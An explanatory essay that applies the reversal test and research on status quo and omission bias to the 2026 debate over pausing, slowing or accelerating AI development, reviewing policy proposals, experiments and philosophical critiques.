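# The Reversal Test and Status Quo Bias in Judging Whether to Slow AI

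## The choice about AI speed and the question of bias

Governments and companies can influence how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) improves. A slowdown is any policy that makes AI capabilities advance more slowly than they otherwise would, and a pause is a slowdown that temporarily stops their advance. Acceleration is any policy that makes them advance faster than they otherwise would. Both slowdown and acceleration have powerful supporters in 2026, who disagree about how dangerous AI is, how soon it will cure diseases and how to weigh the danger against the cures. People may also favour a certain speed merely because they are used to it. In 2006 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to check for this kind of error. In the test, people who reject a change in some quantity say whether they would welcome the opposite change and, if not, explain why.

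Suppose an oncologist called Ruth opposes a pause in AI development because it would delay the treatments she expects AI to find for the cancers that now kill her patients. She also opposes government efforts to speed AI up, such as public money for computing centres. Many people would find her moderate and sensible. Suppose also that one cancer kills 1,000 people a month, and that AI will deliver a cure in 2032 if nobody changes anything. A pause that delayed the cure by a year would cause 12,000 more deaths, and a government programme that brought it forward by a year would prevent 12,000. If those extra deaths are Ruth's reason for opposing the pause, she has an equally strong reason to support the programme she opposes.

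Ruth may have a good answer. Perhaps she thinks hurried development would cause accidents bad enough to outweigh 12,000 lives, while the extra safety from a pause would be worth much less than that. Or she may only feel that the present speed is about right. But nobody chose that speed. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a pseudonymous essay against pausing, traces AI progress to two forces: Moore's law, the long-run growth in computing power, and a surge of investment that depends on debt prices and market sentiment. It would be a coincidence if these forces had produced the best speed for cancer patients. Still, Ruth would vote the same way whether or not she had worked out her answer, so an observer who knew only her two opinions could not tell whether she had.

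### Who wants AI slower or faster

Ruth is invented, but the policies she objects to are real, and most became prominent in the second half of 2026. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) dates the change in public attention to early September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans at most intellectual work. The fear predates Coxon's resignation, and Smith points to an earlier survey of thousands of AI researchers in which the median respondent put the probability of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 to 10 percent.

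The most restrictive proposal in the US Congress comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who summarise it in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Their bill would ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for people who broke the ban. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place, and commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence. The Associated Press reported in September that the bill had the support of several employees of AI companies but faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Outside Congress, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts want a global moratorium on frontier AI, the most capable current systems (Business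 and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*).

A larger and richer group wants to limit the pace of AI development without halting it. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow development deliberately. The signatories wanted the option of slowing down but did not ask anyone to use it yet. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes starting with outside evaluators working inside each company, then coordinating among democracies and finally with authoritarian states. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, the journalists Samrat X and Sharma (2026) report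 that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed the essay, but they suspect that the executives' motives may be partly commercial. World leaders at the United Nations made similar appeals in September. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination and said the situation was urgent enough to need practical solutions.

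Like Ruth, Amodei opposes a pause and hopes for cures, but he wants AI to advance more slowly than it is now. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of the benefits and partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In the same essay, he asks for laws that include speed limits on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build the next generation of AI.

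The US government, by contrast, is trying to speed AI up. On its page *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the White House says that the country is in a race and intends to win it. Its measures include faster federal permits for data centres and the Genesis Mission, in which 15 federal agencies work with industry, universities and national laboratories to apply AI to scientific problems. In September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in their writing, so the phrase covers ordinary AI in government documents but means something far more powerful in the Sanders–Casar bill. On the day of that order, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page White House accord on safety. It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight but leaves the companies to police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI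 "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead and project optimism.

Writers with no official position to defend disagree just as much. Wolajacy fears that investment would collapse during a pause and that progress might never restart, and considers a future without superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of catastrophe. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds that fear hard to understand. She thinks a society that paused AI would very probably start again if the technology were as good as its admirers believe, and that the harm from regulating AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little.

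None of these people or institutions asks for AI to keep improving at exactly its current rate. People seem to hold that view mainly as Ruth does, by rejecting both a slowdown and a speedup.

### Four terms

*Status quo bias* means judging an option better than it is because it keeps things as they are. A man pays £30 a month for a phone contract when his provider sells the identical service for £20, and he says the contract suits him. Had he started on the £20 contract, he would not have switched to the £30 one, so his contentment comes more from already having the contract than from what it provides. Preferring the status quo is not always a bias, though. If changing contracts would cut off his phone in a week when he expects a call from the hospital, he has a good reason not to switch. To accuse someone of the bias, one has to show that such reasons are missing or too weak to justify the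 preference.

A *baseline* is the situation we compare a policy with when we say that it harms or benefits someone, or that it slows something down or speeds it up. Suppose an office worker earned £30,000 last year. Her employer promised her £32,000 for this year but pays her £31,000. She has gained £1,000 compared with last year and lost £1,000 compared with the promise. Both sums are correct, so to judge whether her employer has treated her well, she has to decide which comparison matters. The promise is a reason to choose the second.

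The distinction between *doing and allowing harm* is the difference between causing a harm and letting it happen. A driver who knocks a cyclist off his bicycle and breaks his leg does harm. A driver who goes past a cyclist lying injured on an empty road allows harm. Most people blame both drivers, but many moral views hold that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, even when the injury is the same. Being late for something important might excuse the driver who goes past, but it would not excuse running a cyclist down.

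A *forgone benefit* is a good that people miss, or receive later, because of a policy. If a town council postpones a new bridge by a year, commuters lose nothing they already had, but each spends several extra days driving the long way round. When the benefit is a cure, people can die because of the delay. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Someone can acknowledge these harms and still support a slowdown. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes there for himself, counts delayed benefits to people alive today among the downsides of restraint, but still thinks that a wiser civilisation would probably use a good deal of it. Forgone benefits are easy to overlook because they leave no identifiable victims. If a patient dies of cancer during a pause, no one can say for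 certain that an earlier cure would have saved her.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Asking whether a person's judgement about the speed of AI is biased is different from asking whether a slowdown harms the people who would have benefited from faster progress. Arguments about AI often confuse the two questions, as when someone says that opponents of a pause merely fear change, and someone else replies that a pause would kill patients. The reply may be true, but it does not address how opponents of a pause came to their opinion.

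Ruth might hold her two opinions out of habit and still be right by luck. Evidence of bias removes a reason for trusting her judgement, but it does not show that the opposite judgement is true. Suppose instead that she has no bias and has worked everything out with care. She concludes that with a one-year pause, 12,000 people would die because the cure came late, but 13,000 would be saved from fatal accidents, a net gain of 1,000 lives. If a pause does harm to the 12,000, she may think that a margin of 1,000 is far too small to justify it, just as most people would not let a surgeon kill one patient to save two. If a pause only allows the 12,000 to die of a disease they already have, the margin may be enough. She might even argue that the companies would be doing harm to the 13,000 by going ahead. She cannot tell from her figures which description is right.

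Both questions nonetheless depend on what one treats as the normal state of affairs. Bias toward the status quo requires a status quo, and with AI it is unclear what that is. A driver rolling down a hill that gets steeper can keep her feet off the pedals and gain speed, or brake harder and harder to stay at 50 kilometres an hour. Either could count as carrying on as before. AI development may be in a similar position, since Amodei reports that progress has been drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026 as AI takes over more of the work of building AI. Leaving the laws alone would then mean letting the speed rise, and holding the speed where it is would take new laws. If Ruth says that she wants things left as they are, she could mean either. Other people use "status quo" to mean an arrangement between companies, with no particular speed in mind. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace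 the Frontier?*, uses the term for a handful of unencumbered technology companies racing for customers and investors, which he regards as a recipe for the worst possible outcomes.

The question about harm depends on the normal state of affairs for a different reason. A pause harms a patient if it leaves her worse off than she would be in some other situation, and people disagree about what that other situation is. If the normal course of events includes a cure in 2032, a pause takes a year of possible treatment away from her. But if the normal course is the life she would lead if AI never advanced beyond its present state, a pause takes nothing from her, and the cure is an added benefit whenever it comes.

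Laws can change what people consider normal without changing anything about the patient or the disease. American companies may generally train more powerful models today, so an official who stopped a company from doing so would seem to be intervening. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, as Cappelletti describes it, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. An official who withheld approval from a system that might find the cure would then seem to be leaving things as they were, although the patient would wait just as long for treatment.

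## Evidence that people favour the status quo and inaction

Like a law, a sentence in a questionnaire can make an option the normal one without changing the option itself. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, tested such sentences on 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree. One question asked students to imagine that they had inherited money from a great-uncle and could invest it in a moderately risky company, a riskier company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Some students read only that they had inherited a large sum. Others read that much of it was already in one of the four investments and that moving it would cost almost nothing.

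Of the students who read only about a sum of money, 32 percent chose municipal bonds. The share was 47 percent among those who read that their great-uncle had held municipal bonds, and 21 percent among those who read that he had held something else. These groups were small (the 47 percent were 9 students out of 19), and the differences for the other three investments could easily have been due to chance. The case for a bias rests on the full set of questions, which also covered job offers, car colours and a road safety budget. Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled them and estimated that an option that half of people would pick from a neutral list would be chosen by 59 percent if it were the status quo.

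Another of their questions is closer to a choice of speed, because the answer was an amount. Students played a water commissioner who had to divide scarce water between a town and nearby farmers. Everyone saw the same information about both sides' needs, but the amount the previous commissioner had given the town varied. Students who read that it was 100,000 acre-feet gave the town 153,000 on average, while those who read that it was 300,000 gave it 200,000. The old figure affected the answers a good deal, but tripling it raised the average by less than a third.

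Actual customers seem at least as attached to what they have. Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991), in *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, studied how Californian households valued a reliable electricity supply. Some households had far fewer power cuts than others. According to Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, each household chose among six combinations of reliability and price, including its current service. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2 percent put their own service first, and only 5.7 percent wanted the other group's service at a 30 percent discount. In the group with the unreliable supply, 58.3 percent put their own service first, and 5.8 percent were willing to pay 30 percent more for the more reliable one.

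The two groups had similar incomes and used similar amounts of electricity, so income and usage explain little of the gap. But Kahneman and colleagues could not rule out that households with frequent cuts had learned to live with them. A family that already owns a gas stove and candles has less to gain from a reliable supply than a family without them.

In the best-known experiment, reported in *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, Knetsch (1989) gave coffee mugs to 76 students and later offered each a large bar of Swiss chocolate in exchange. Only 11 percent accepted. He gave the chocolate to another 87 students and offered them the mug, and 10 percent accepted. A further 55 students started with nothing and could take either, and 56 percent took the mug. If owning a mug had made no difference, about 44 percent of the mug owners would have traded it for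 chocolate.

Those students may not have made a mistake. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) cite these experiments as grounds for suspecting a similar bias in ethics, but they suggest that the students may simply have grown fond of their gifts. Someone who has grown fond of a mug has a reason to keep it, even if she would have picked the chocolate ten minutes earlier. Bostrom and Ord think fondness is a less likely explanation for the portfolio and electricity choices. They add that it does not justify an ethical judgement, which is supposed to be about what is best rather than what the judge likes. A minister's fondness for the present speed of AI is therefore not a reason for everyone else to accept it.

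### Loss aversion

The usual explanation for these results is *loss aversion*, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Kahneman and colleagues put the ratio at about two to one for small and moderate sums of money. Suppose a woman is choosing between two jobs. One pays £100 a month more, and the other has a shorter commute, which she also values at £100 a month. If she has neither job yet, she should be indifferent. If she already has the better-paid job, she stays, because losing £100 in pay would feel like losing £200 and the shorter commute is worth only £100 to her. If she already has the job with the shorter commute, she stays there too, because losing the commute would outweigh the extra pay in the same way.

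Kahneman and colleagues support this explanation with another mug experiment, with 77 students. Some received a mug and said, for each of a series of prices, whether they would sell it. Others received nothing and said, for the same prices, whether they would rather have a mug or the money. Students in both groups would go home with either a mug or some cash, so they faced the same choice. Yet the median owner wanted $7.12 for the mug, while the median student without one preferred the money once it reached $3.12.

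In a related experiment, 56 percent of students who had been given a pen chose a pen over two chocolate bars, compared with 24 percent of other students. But they did not rate the pen as any more attractive than the other students did. Owning the pen seems to have made them more reluctant to give it up, but not fonder of it, as loss aversion predicts. The result also counts against the simplest version of the idea that people grow fond of their gifts.

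Some economists doubt that loss aversion is the cause. Plott and Zeiler (2005) dispute this explanation of Knetsch's mug experiment in *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory*. In some laboratory experiments, the reluctance to trade disappeared when the experimenters changed the procedure. People may also differ in how they weigh gains and losses. *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes*, which reports an exchange experiment on 607 people and a repeat on another 417, treats some of them as genuinely "gain-loving", meaning that they give gains more weight than losses. If that is right, we can infer little about a particular person, such as Ruth the oncologist, from evidence about the average student.

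### Keeping things the same and doing nothing

Knetsch's students kept their mugs by sitting still, and had to hold up a piece of coloured paper to trade. The heir to a portfolio likewise keeps it by leaving it alone. So these people may have cared about keeping what they had, or they may have preferred not to act. The second possibility is related to *omission bias*, which means judging harm that follows from inaction less bad than equal or smaller harm that follows from action, where nothing justifies the difference. (Whether something does justify it is a question for moral philosophy.)

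Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission bias*, separated the preference for the status quo from the preference for inaction by inventing cases in which things change unless somebody acts. In one case, an investment manager asks Frank whether he objects to moving his money from Company B to Company A, and Frank does not object. Henry already has shares in Company A, and when his manager asks whether he objects to moving to Company B, he objects and keeps his shares. Both men end up with Company A and then learn that they would have been $1,200 better off with Company B. Frank should feel worse if people mainly regret change, while Henry should feel worse if people mainly regret their own actions.

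Twenty people ranked how bad the characters would feel in this story and four similar ones, about a plane crash, a college course, a lost job and a missed flight. Fourteen usually thought the person who had acted to keep things the same, as Henry had, would feel worse, while only four usually chose the person who had let the change happen.

A second experiment tested choices instead of feelings. Fifty people worked through five problems, each with two options that were better in different ways, such as two insurance policies. Suppose a customer has policy B. In one version, she keeps it unless she asks for policy A. In another, the insurer will move her to policy A unless she objects. Policy B is the status quo in both versions, so a customer who does nothing in either, keeping B in the first and moving to A in the second, shows a preference for inaction.

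To test for a preference for the status quo, Ritov and Baron varied a customer's current insurance policy while keeping the result of inaction the same. In one version, she has policy B and will keep it if she does nothing. In another, she has policy A, but her insurer will switch her to B if she does nothing. Since inaction leads to B in both cases, people who choose B more often when they already have it are favouring what they have.

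People usually chose the same option in both versions, changing their choice in only about a quarter of comparisons. In the comparisons about inaction, 72 percent of the changes favoured doing nothing, while in those about the status quo, 51 percent favoured the status quo, which is about what chance would produce. In this experiment, then, the preference for inaction was clearly stronger than the preference for the status quo.

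Some preference for the status quo remained. In some versions people had to press a key to get either option, so neither counted as doing nothing, yet 62 percent of the changes favoured the status quo. A third experiment again suggested a preference for inaction. It made no difference which option was the current one when people filled in a number that would make two options equally good, but people deciding whether to object to a change tended to let it happen. Ritov and Baron concluded that omission bias accounts for at least part of the status quo bias reported by earlier researchers.

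Ritov and Baron's explanation is that people judge an action by comparing it with what would have happened otherwise, but treat the result of inaction as neutral. If a patient gets worse after a doctor prescribes a drug, her family will ask how she would have done without it, but if the doctor prescribed nothing, they may never ask whether the drug would have helped. Loss aversion can fit this account too, provided people measure losses from what inaction would bring and not from what they have now.

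All these cases were imaginary, and the samples were small. Ritov and Baron accept that familiarity might matter more to people who had actually lived with policy B for ten years. In later experiments, reported in *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov varied the status quo and the role of action independently. People always thought worse of an action that led to the worse of two outcomes than of an omission that did, and most of the experiments showed an overall bias towards omission. When the outcome was the better one, the gap shrank or reversed, so people do sometimes give credit for acting.

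### Replications and good reasons for staying put

The students in the 1988 experiments were split among so many versions of each question that some groups were tiny. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, calculated that the original study had on average only a 57 percent chance of detecting effects of the size it reported. They published their plans in advance, then asked 311 Americans two of its questions, on the road safety budget and the colour of a new car. A year later they asked another 316 the same two questions and two more. They found good support for a status quo bias in the questions about the road safety budget, the inherited portfolio and the choice of college job. The effect was strongest for the budget and weaker for the portfolio, where several comparisons were not statistically significant.

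The question about the colour of a new car gave little or no support for status quo bias. Xiao and colleagues suggest this is because changing the colour is easy and the buyer knows exactly what she will get. Changing jobs might mean moving house, losing friends or ending up with a worse boss, even if the questionnaire mentions none of this. If people prefer the status quo mainly when change could bring losses or uncertainty, some of what looks like bias may be ordinary caution. The result also weakens Samuelson and Zeckhauser's argument that the bias appears even when a question doesn't mention gains or losses, since the car colour question was part of their evidence.

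In *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making*, Pilli and Nallur (2025) had a chatbot ask 756 people the budget, portfolio and job questions. After a simple conversation, the results matched earlier studies on two of the three questions. A more demanding conversation pushed the results towards a stronger bias, but the bias was statistically significant in only one case.

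Omission bias has also replicated fairly well. Jamison, Yay and Feldman, in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated a 1991 experiment with 313 people, who again judged harm through action more immoral than harm through inaction. The replication database FORRT, in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, lists this replication as a success. The meta-analysis *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* combines 21 samples and reports an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect (95 percent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). There were some signs that journals had favoured positive results. The effect was also larger when people assigned blame than when they made decisions, so a voter might condemn a minister more harshly for acting than for failing to act, yet choose to act in the minister's place.

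People can have good reasons to keep the status quo. Switching often takes money or effort, and so does finding out whether it would be worthwhile. The existing arrangement may also be evidence of what works, because whoever chose it may have known something relevant. Samuelson and Zeckhauser admit that their students might have kept the road safety budget because they assumed somebody had set it for a good reason.

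Car insurance shows how hard it can be to separate these explanations. In the early 1990s, New Jersey drivers got a cheap policy with a limited right to sue unless they paid more for the full right, while Pennsylvania drivers got the full right unless they gave it up for a lower price. Xiao and colleagues report that about 20 percent of New Jersey drivers bought the full right, while 75 percent of Pennsylvanians kept it. The gap might be due to loss aversion, laziness, or a belief that the state had recommended its standard policy. *Partitioning default effects* (2011) describes all three as possible reasons why people accept defaults. Its experiments, in which people chose between cheap, inefficient light bulbs and expensive, efficient ones, show that the default can also change preferences by serving as the point of comparison.

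These excuses apply only partly to AI. A driver can reasonably suppose that an official thought about the standard insurance policy, but nobody chose the speed of AI as a whole, so people don't have the same reason to trust it. Switching costs do apply, since a pause could leave expensive data centres idle and put people out of work.

### What a poll about the pace of AI can show

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 adults whether AI should advance faster, at the same pace or more slowly, and 550 say more slowly, 300 say at the same pace and 150 say faster. The 550 want to change the present speed. A bias towards the present speed would draw people to "at the same pace" and away from both other answers.

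Some of the 550 may still be attached to a different status quo. A translator, for example, might want AI to slow down so that she can keep a job she likes. She would want to change the speed of AI in order to preserve her working life. Her preference could be a bias or a sensible response to the prospect of losing her income.

The 300 middle answers are no easier to interpret. Some of these people may have a reasoned case against both changes, as Ruth might. Others may have no opinion and have picked the least committal answer. A few may have a status quo bias. They all gave the same answer, so the poll cannot show how many belong to each group, and a larger sample would not help.

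A researcher could get better evidence from an experiment that described an imaginary country to two randomly chosen groups, telling one that the country's AI systems double in ability every year and the other that they double every two years. Both groups would read the same account of the risks and benefits and then say what speed they would choose. If the first group chose a much higher speed than the second, the starting speed would have influenced them, as the previous commissioner's figure influenced the students who divided the water. This result would not quite prove a bias, because some people might reasonably take the current speed as a clue to what is feasible.

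AI may already be speeding up, so a poll could also split the middle answer into leaving the laws alone and passing laws to hold the pace steady. If people behave as they did in Ritov and Baron's experiments, more of them will favour leaving the laws alone, because it requires no action, even if it brings a larger change. This is a guess based on 50 people choosing between things like insurance policies. But if it is right, a public that likes the present pace of AI might still be reluctant to support the laws needed to keep it.

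## The reversal test, the double reversal test and their critics

Psychologists detect status quo bias by giving different groups different starting points. This method doesn't work on one person who has already made up her mind, because she has had only one starting point. The reversal test is designed for such cases. Bostrom and Ord devised it for arguments about human enhancement, and their main example is a safe, affordable genetic treatment that would make everyone more intelligent.

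Some people expect such a treatment to do more harm than good. Cleverer people might get bored sooner, for instance, or invent deadlier weapons. Bostrom and Ord respond by asking whether it would be good to make everyone slightly less intelligent by some equally safe method. Most of these critics would presumably say no, which commits them to the view that human intelligence is at a *local optimum*, a value from which a small move in either direction makes things worse.

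In its general form, the reversal test applies to someone who thinks that a proposed change in some quantity would have bad consequences overall. If she thinks that changing the same quantity in the opposite direction would also have bad consequences overall, it is up to her to "explain why our position cannot be improved through changes to this parameter". Bostrom and Ord conclude that if she cannot, there is reason to suspect her of status quo bias.

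### Why the present value is unlikely to be the best

Suppose a school starts at 9:00, and a parent says that starting ten minutes earlier would be bad and so would starting ten minutes later. As far as anyone else knows, the best starting time is equally likely to be any minute between 7:00 and 11:00, and other times are worse the further they are from it. The parent is right about both changes only if the best time is within five minutes of 9:00. If it were 9:08, moving to 9:10 would be an improvement. The chance that she is right is therefore 10 in 240, or about 4 percent, so it is reasonable to ask what reasons she has for her view.

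The same reasoning applies to any quantity x that varies smoothly. If V(x) is the value of its consequences, a small increase in x makes things better where the slope V′(x) is positive, and a small decrease does where it is negative. Both small changes can make things worse only where the slope is zero, and a typical curve is flat at only a few points. Bostrom and Ord therefore think it implausible that the actual value is at one of these points, unless there is some special reason for it to be there.

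Large changes are harder to judge this way. If the parent had rejected a two-hour change in each direction, she would be right if the best time was between 8:00 and 10:00, so she would have an even chance. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the test tends to be less conclusive when the change is very large, because a wide range is more likely to contain a local optimum than a narrow one.

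The calculation also assumes that 9:00 is unrelated to the best starting time. If the head teacher had tried several starting times over ten years and kept 9:00 because attendance was highest, it would be no coincidence if 9:00 were near the best time. The argument from coincidence is strong only when nobody chose the present value carefully and nothing else has pushed it towards a good one.

Even then, the test puts a burden of proof on people without showing that they are wrong. Some opponents of a change escape this burden because they would welcome the opposite change. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects to genetic enhancement partly because he thinks parents should be open to children they have not designed. Bostrom and Ord accept that he may pass the test, since he seems to believe that parents already have too much influence over what their children are like.

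In a report that Bostrom and Ord discuss, the US President's Council on Bioethics suggested that much longer lives might be worth less to the people living them, and asked whether it would then make sense to undo some of the last century's gains in life expectancy. The Council said that it would not favour doing so, and that it did not regard the present lifespan as ideal either, but it did not explain why both a longer and a shorter life would be worse.

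The test also applies only to claims about consequences. Someone who believes that editing an embryo violates the future child's rights can object to editing for either higher or lower intelligence without claiming that the present level is best. Bostrom and Ord allow for such moral constraints. But if the objector adds that enhancement would make society less happy, that is a claim about consequences, and they can ask whether a less intelligent society would be happier.

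### Four answers and a real local optimum

Bostrom and Ord consider four ways someone might meet the burden. One is to argue that evolution has already produced the best value. This works well for the size of the human heart relative to the body, since natural selection would have removed people whose hearts were much too small or too large. Anyone who thinks the average heart is the wrong size ought to explain why natural selection did not correct it.

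Intelligence is a less promising case. A bigger brain needs more energy, which mattered when food was scarce, and a baby's head had to fit through the birth canal. Food is now plentiful in rich countries, and surgeons can perform caesareans. Evolution may also have missed improvements that required several unlikely mutations at once. Even a trait that evolution perfected may not be good for us, because natural selection favours whatever helps people pass on their genes. Bostrom and Ord point out that a capacity for cruelty might have helped people do that.

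Another answer to the reversal test is that change costs too much. The metric system is better than customary American units, but replacing every road sign, tool and textbook might cost more than the improvement is worth. Someone who gives this answer can admit that a better arrangement exists and only has to show that switching to it is not worthwhile.

Height is a case where the status quo wins on these grounds. Suppose a safe treatment would make everyone four inches taller. Clothes, buildings and vehicles fit people of today's heights, so the change would be expensive, and there is no obvious benefit in everybody being taller. Bostrom and Ord therefore accept that it may be better to leave height alone. (They add that the example is artificial, since in reality people have been growing taller because they eat better.)

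Greater intelligence would have transition costs too. Schools might have to rewrite their curricula, and some games would become too easy. But these costs would occur only once, while the benefits would be permanent. A change that costs £10 billion and brings in £1 billion a year has paid for itself after ten years, ignoring interest. Bostrom and Ord admit that nobody can add up all the costs and benefits of enhancement in this way, so people have to rely on intuition, which status quo bias may have affected.

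The third answer is about risk. Suppose a change has a 90 percent chance of producing a gain of 10 and a 10 percent chance of producing a loss of 200. Its expected value is 9 minus 20, or minus 11, so it is better to leave things alone even though the change would probably help. If the possible gain were 30, the expected value would be 7. Bostrom and Ord stress that uncertainty includes the chance of unexpectedly good results. More intelligent people might also be better at preventing disasters such as pandemics, so refusing enhancement has risks of its own.

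Bostrom and Ord illustrate how hard it is to foresee the benefits of cognitive enhancement by imagining a tribe of Australopithecus, early relatives of modern humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have predicted literature or music. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, is less sure that the tribe would have been better off. Its members would probably have lived longer, but he cites evidence that people in pre-industrial groups are at least as happy as people in industrial societies. If he is right, the example shows that enhancement can have large unforeseen effects, but not that most of them are good for the people concerned.

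The last of the four answers relies on a *person-affecting view*, which counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. Suppose a couple could have either of two children, and one would be more intelligent. On this view, they have no general reason to choose the more intelligent one for that child's sake, because a child they never have is not made worse off.

Bostrom and Ord reply that people who hold this view would still think it wrong to select embryos for severe cognitive disability. If their reason is the effect on people who are already alive, they should also consider that more intelligent children might find cures for those people and look after them better in old age. The objection is weaker still when the treatment is for adults. Hardly anyone would eat lead paint to become slightly less intelligent, and if losing a little intelligence is bad for someone, gaining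 a little should be good for her unless she already has exactly the right amount. A very large gain might turn her into a different person, but Bostrom and Ord observe that children change enormously as they grow up and nobody thinks this is bad for them.

They conclude that none of the four answers justifies opposing a moderate increase in intelligence. A footnote, however, describes a local optimum that doesn't depend on coincidence. If a woman's welfare is exactly average for her society, making her either better or worse off moves her away from the average and makes the society less equal. The status quo is best for equality in her case because inequality is a measure of how far apart people's welfare levels are.

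### The poisoned water supply

Transition costs are a convenient excuse, because they are hard to measure and apply to almost any change. Bostrom and Ord designed the *double reversal test* partly to deal with them. It begins with a hypothetical disaster in which a chemical that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and threatens to lower average intelligence from 100 to 95 on some scale. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently adds 5 points. Few would object if people took it and the average stayed at 100.

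Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear. If nobody does anything, people will gradually recover from its effects and the average will rise to 105. They could prevent the rise by adding more poison to the water or having brain surgery, but Bostrom and Ord think either would be absurd. Leaving things alone would produce a population with the therapy and without the poison, the same result as giving the therapy to people who had never been poisoned. So if it is good to let the average rise to 105 in the story, it should be good to raise it to 105 in real life.

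The double reversal test, in its general form, is for someone who wants a quantity neither raised nor lowered. She imagines that a natural factor is about to move it in one direction and asks whether it would be good to intervene to cancel the effect. If so, she imagines that the factor is later about to vanish and asks whether it would be good to reverse the intervention. If she thinks not, Bostrom and Ord say there is a strong but not conclusive case for making the same intervention even without the natural factor.

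The story works by separating two meanings of "status quo", the current value of a quantity and what will happen if nobody intervenes. Usually the two are the same. When the chemical arrives, however, people have to act to keep intelligence at 100. When it is about to leave, they have to act again to keep intelligence there, and this time they would rather not. Someone attached to the number 100 would want to act both times. Ritov and Baron's insurance questions relied on a similar separation.

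The double test has the advantage of taking transition costs into account without anyone having to add them up. Schools will need new curricula whether intelligence rises because of a treatment or because a poison has gone. If people would let it rise anyway, they seem to think the benefits are worth the disruption. The test does not always favour an increase. Suppose people had taken growth hormone to prevent a fall in average height, and the cause of the fall then disappeared. Bostrom and Ord accept that people might have good reason to stop taking the hormone and keep average height the same.

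Bostrom and Ord also consider whether the two routes to 105 might have different consequences. People will have got used to the therapy by the time the chemical vanishes, so they may find its effects less disturbing, but this difference is surely too small to settle whether enhancement is good. A more serious worry is that a deliberate enhancement would set a precedent for going further. Bostrom and Ord ask anyone with this worry to imagine a series of poisonings, each followed by a therapy and a recovery, until intelligence is far above its present level, and to say at what point people should have refused the therapy or kept the poison.

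This is a good reply, but the argument has a gap elsewhere, because undoing a change can itself do harm. Suppose that a rise to 105 would bring benefits worth 2 and disruption worth 3, for a net loss of 1, and that the surgery needed to prevent it would bring a loss of 4, counting both money and complications. When the chemical is about to vanish, people should let intelligence rise, because a loss of 1 is better than a loss of 4. If there had never been any chemical, they should refuse the therapy, because refusing would leave them no worse off. Their answers would differ without any bias or inconsistency.

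A version of the story with an easy way back would close this gap. If people could keep intelligence at 100 just by giving up a daily pill, but went on taking it, they would show that they preferred 105. The height example is already like this, since people only have to stop taking a hormone. Tellingly, Bostrom and Ord find the status quo much easier to defend there than in the story where the alternatives are poison and brain surgery.

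The other difficulty is that people may refuse to undo the therapy merely because they prefer to do nothing, a preference that Ritov and Baron found in their experiments. A person who opposes enhancement but would let the poison vanish seems to hold conflicting opinions. Either opinion could result from a bias, so she cannot tell from the conflict alone which to give up.

Philosophers have made little use of the double reversal test. Clarke found nobody who had applied it in a published article or book by 2016, although Alfred Nordmann and Christian Weidemann had both criticised it. Weidemann did so in a 2009 chapter on the burden of proof in applied ethics.

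### Who should have to prove what

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, objects to a habit he finds throughout the ethics of new technology, where writers suppose that a technology might be possible and a sentence later discuss it as though it were on its way. People who warned about global warming had to produce evidence that the threat was real. Bostrom and Ord, he complains, instead require people who decline to prepare for an unknowable future of enhancement to prove that they are not biased. He compares this to creationists who want schools to teach creationism because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution.

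Clarke thinks the comparison fails. Creationists ask for equal treatment for the two theories, which lets them avoid the overwhelming evidence for evolution. Opponents of enhancement have no comparable body of evidence that someone could use the reversal test to avoid. The test also applies only to people who have already said that a change would have bad consequences, so it does not apply to a biologist who thinks it is too early to say what enhancement would do.

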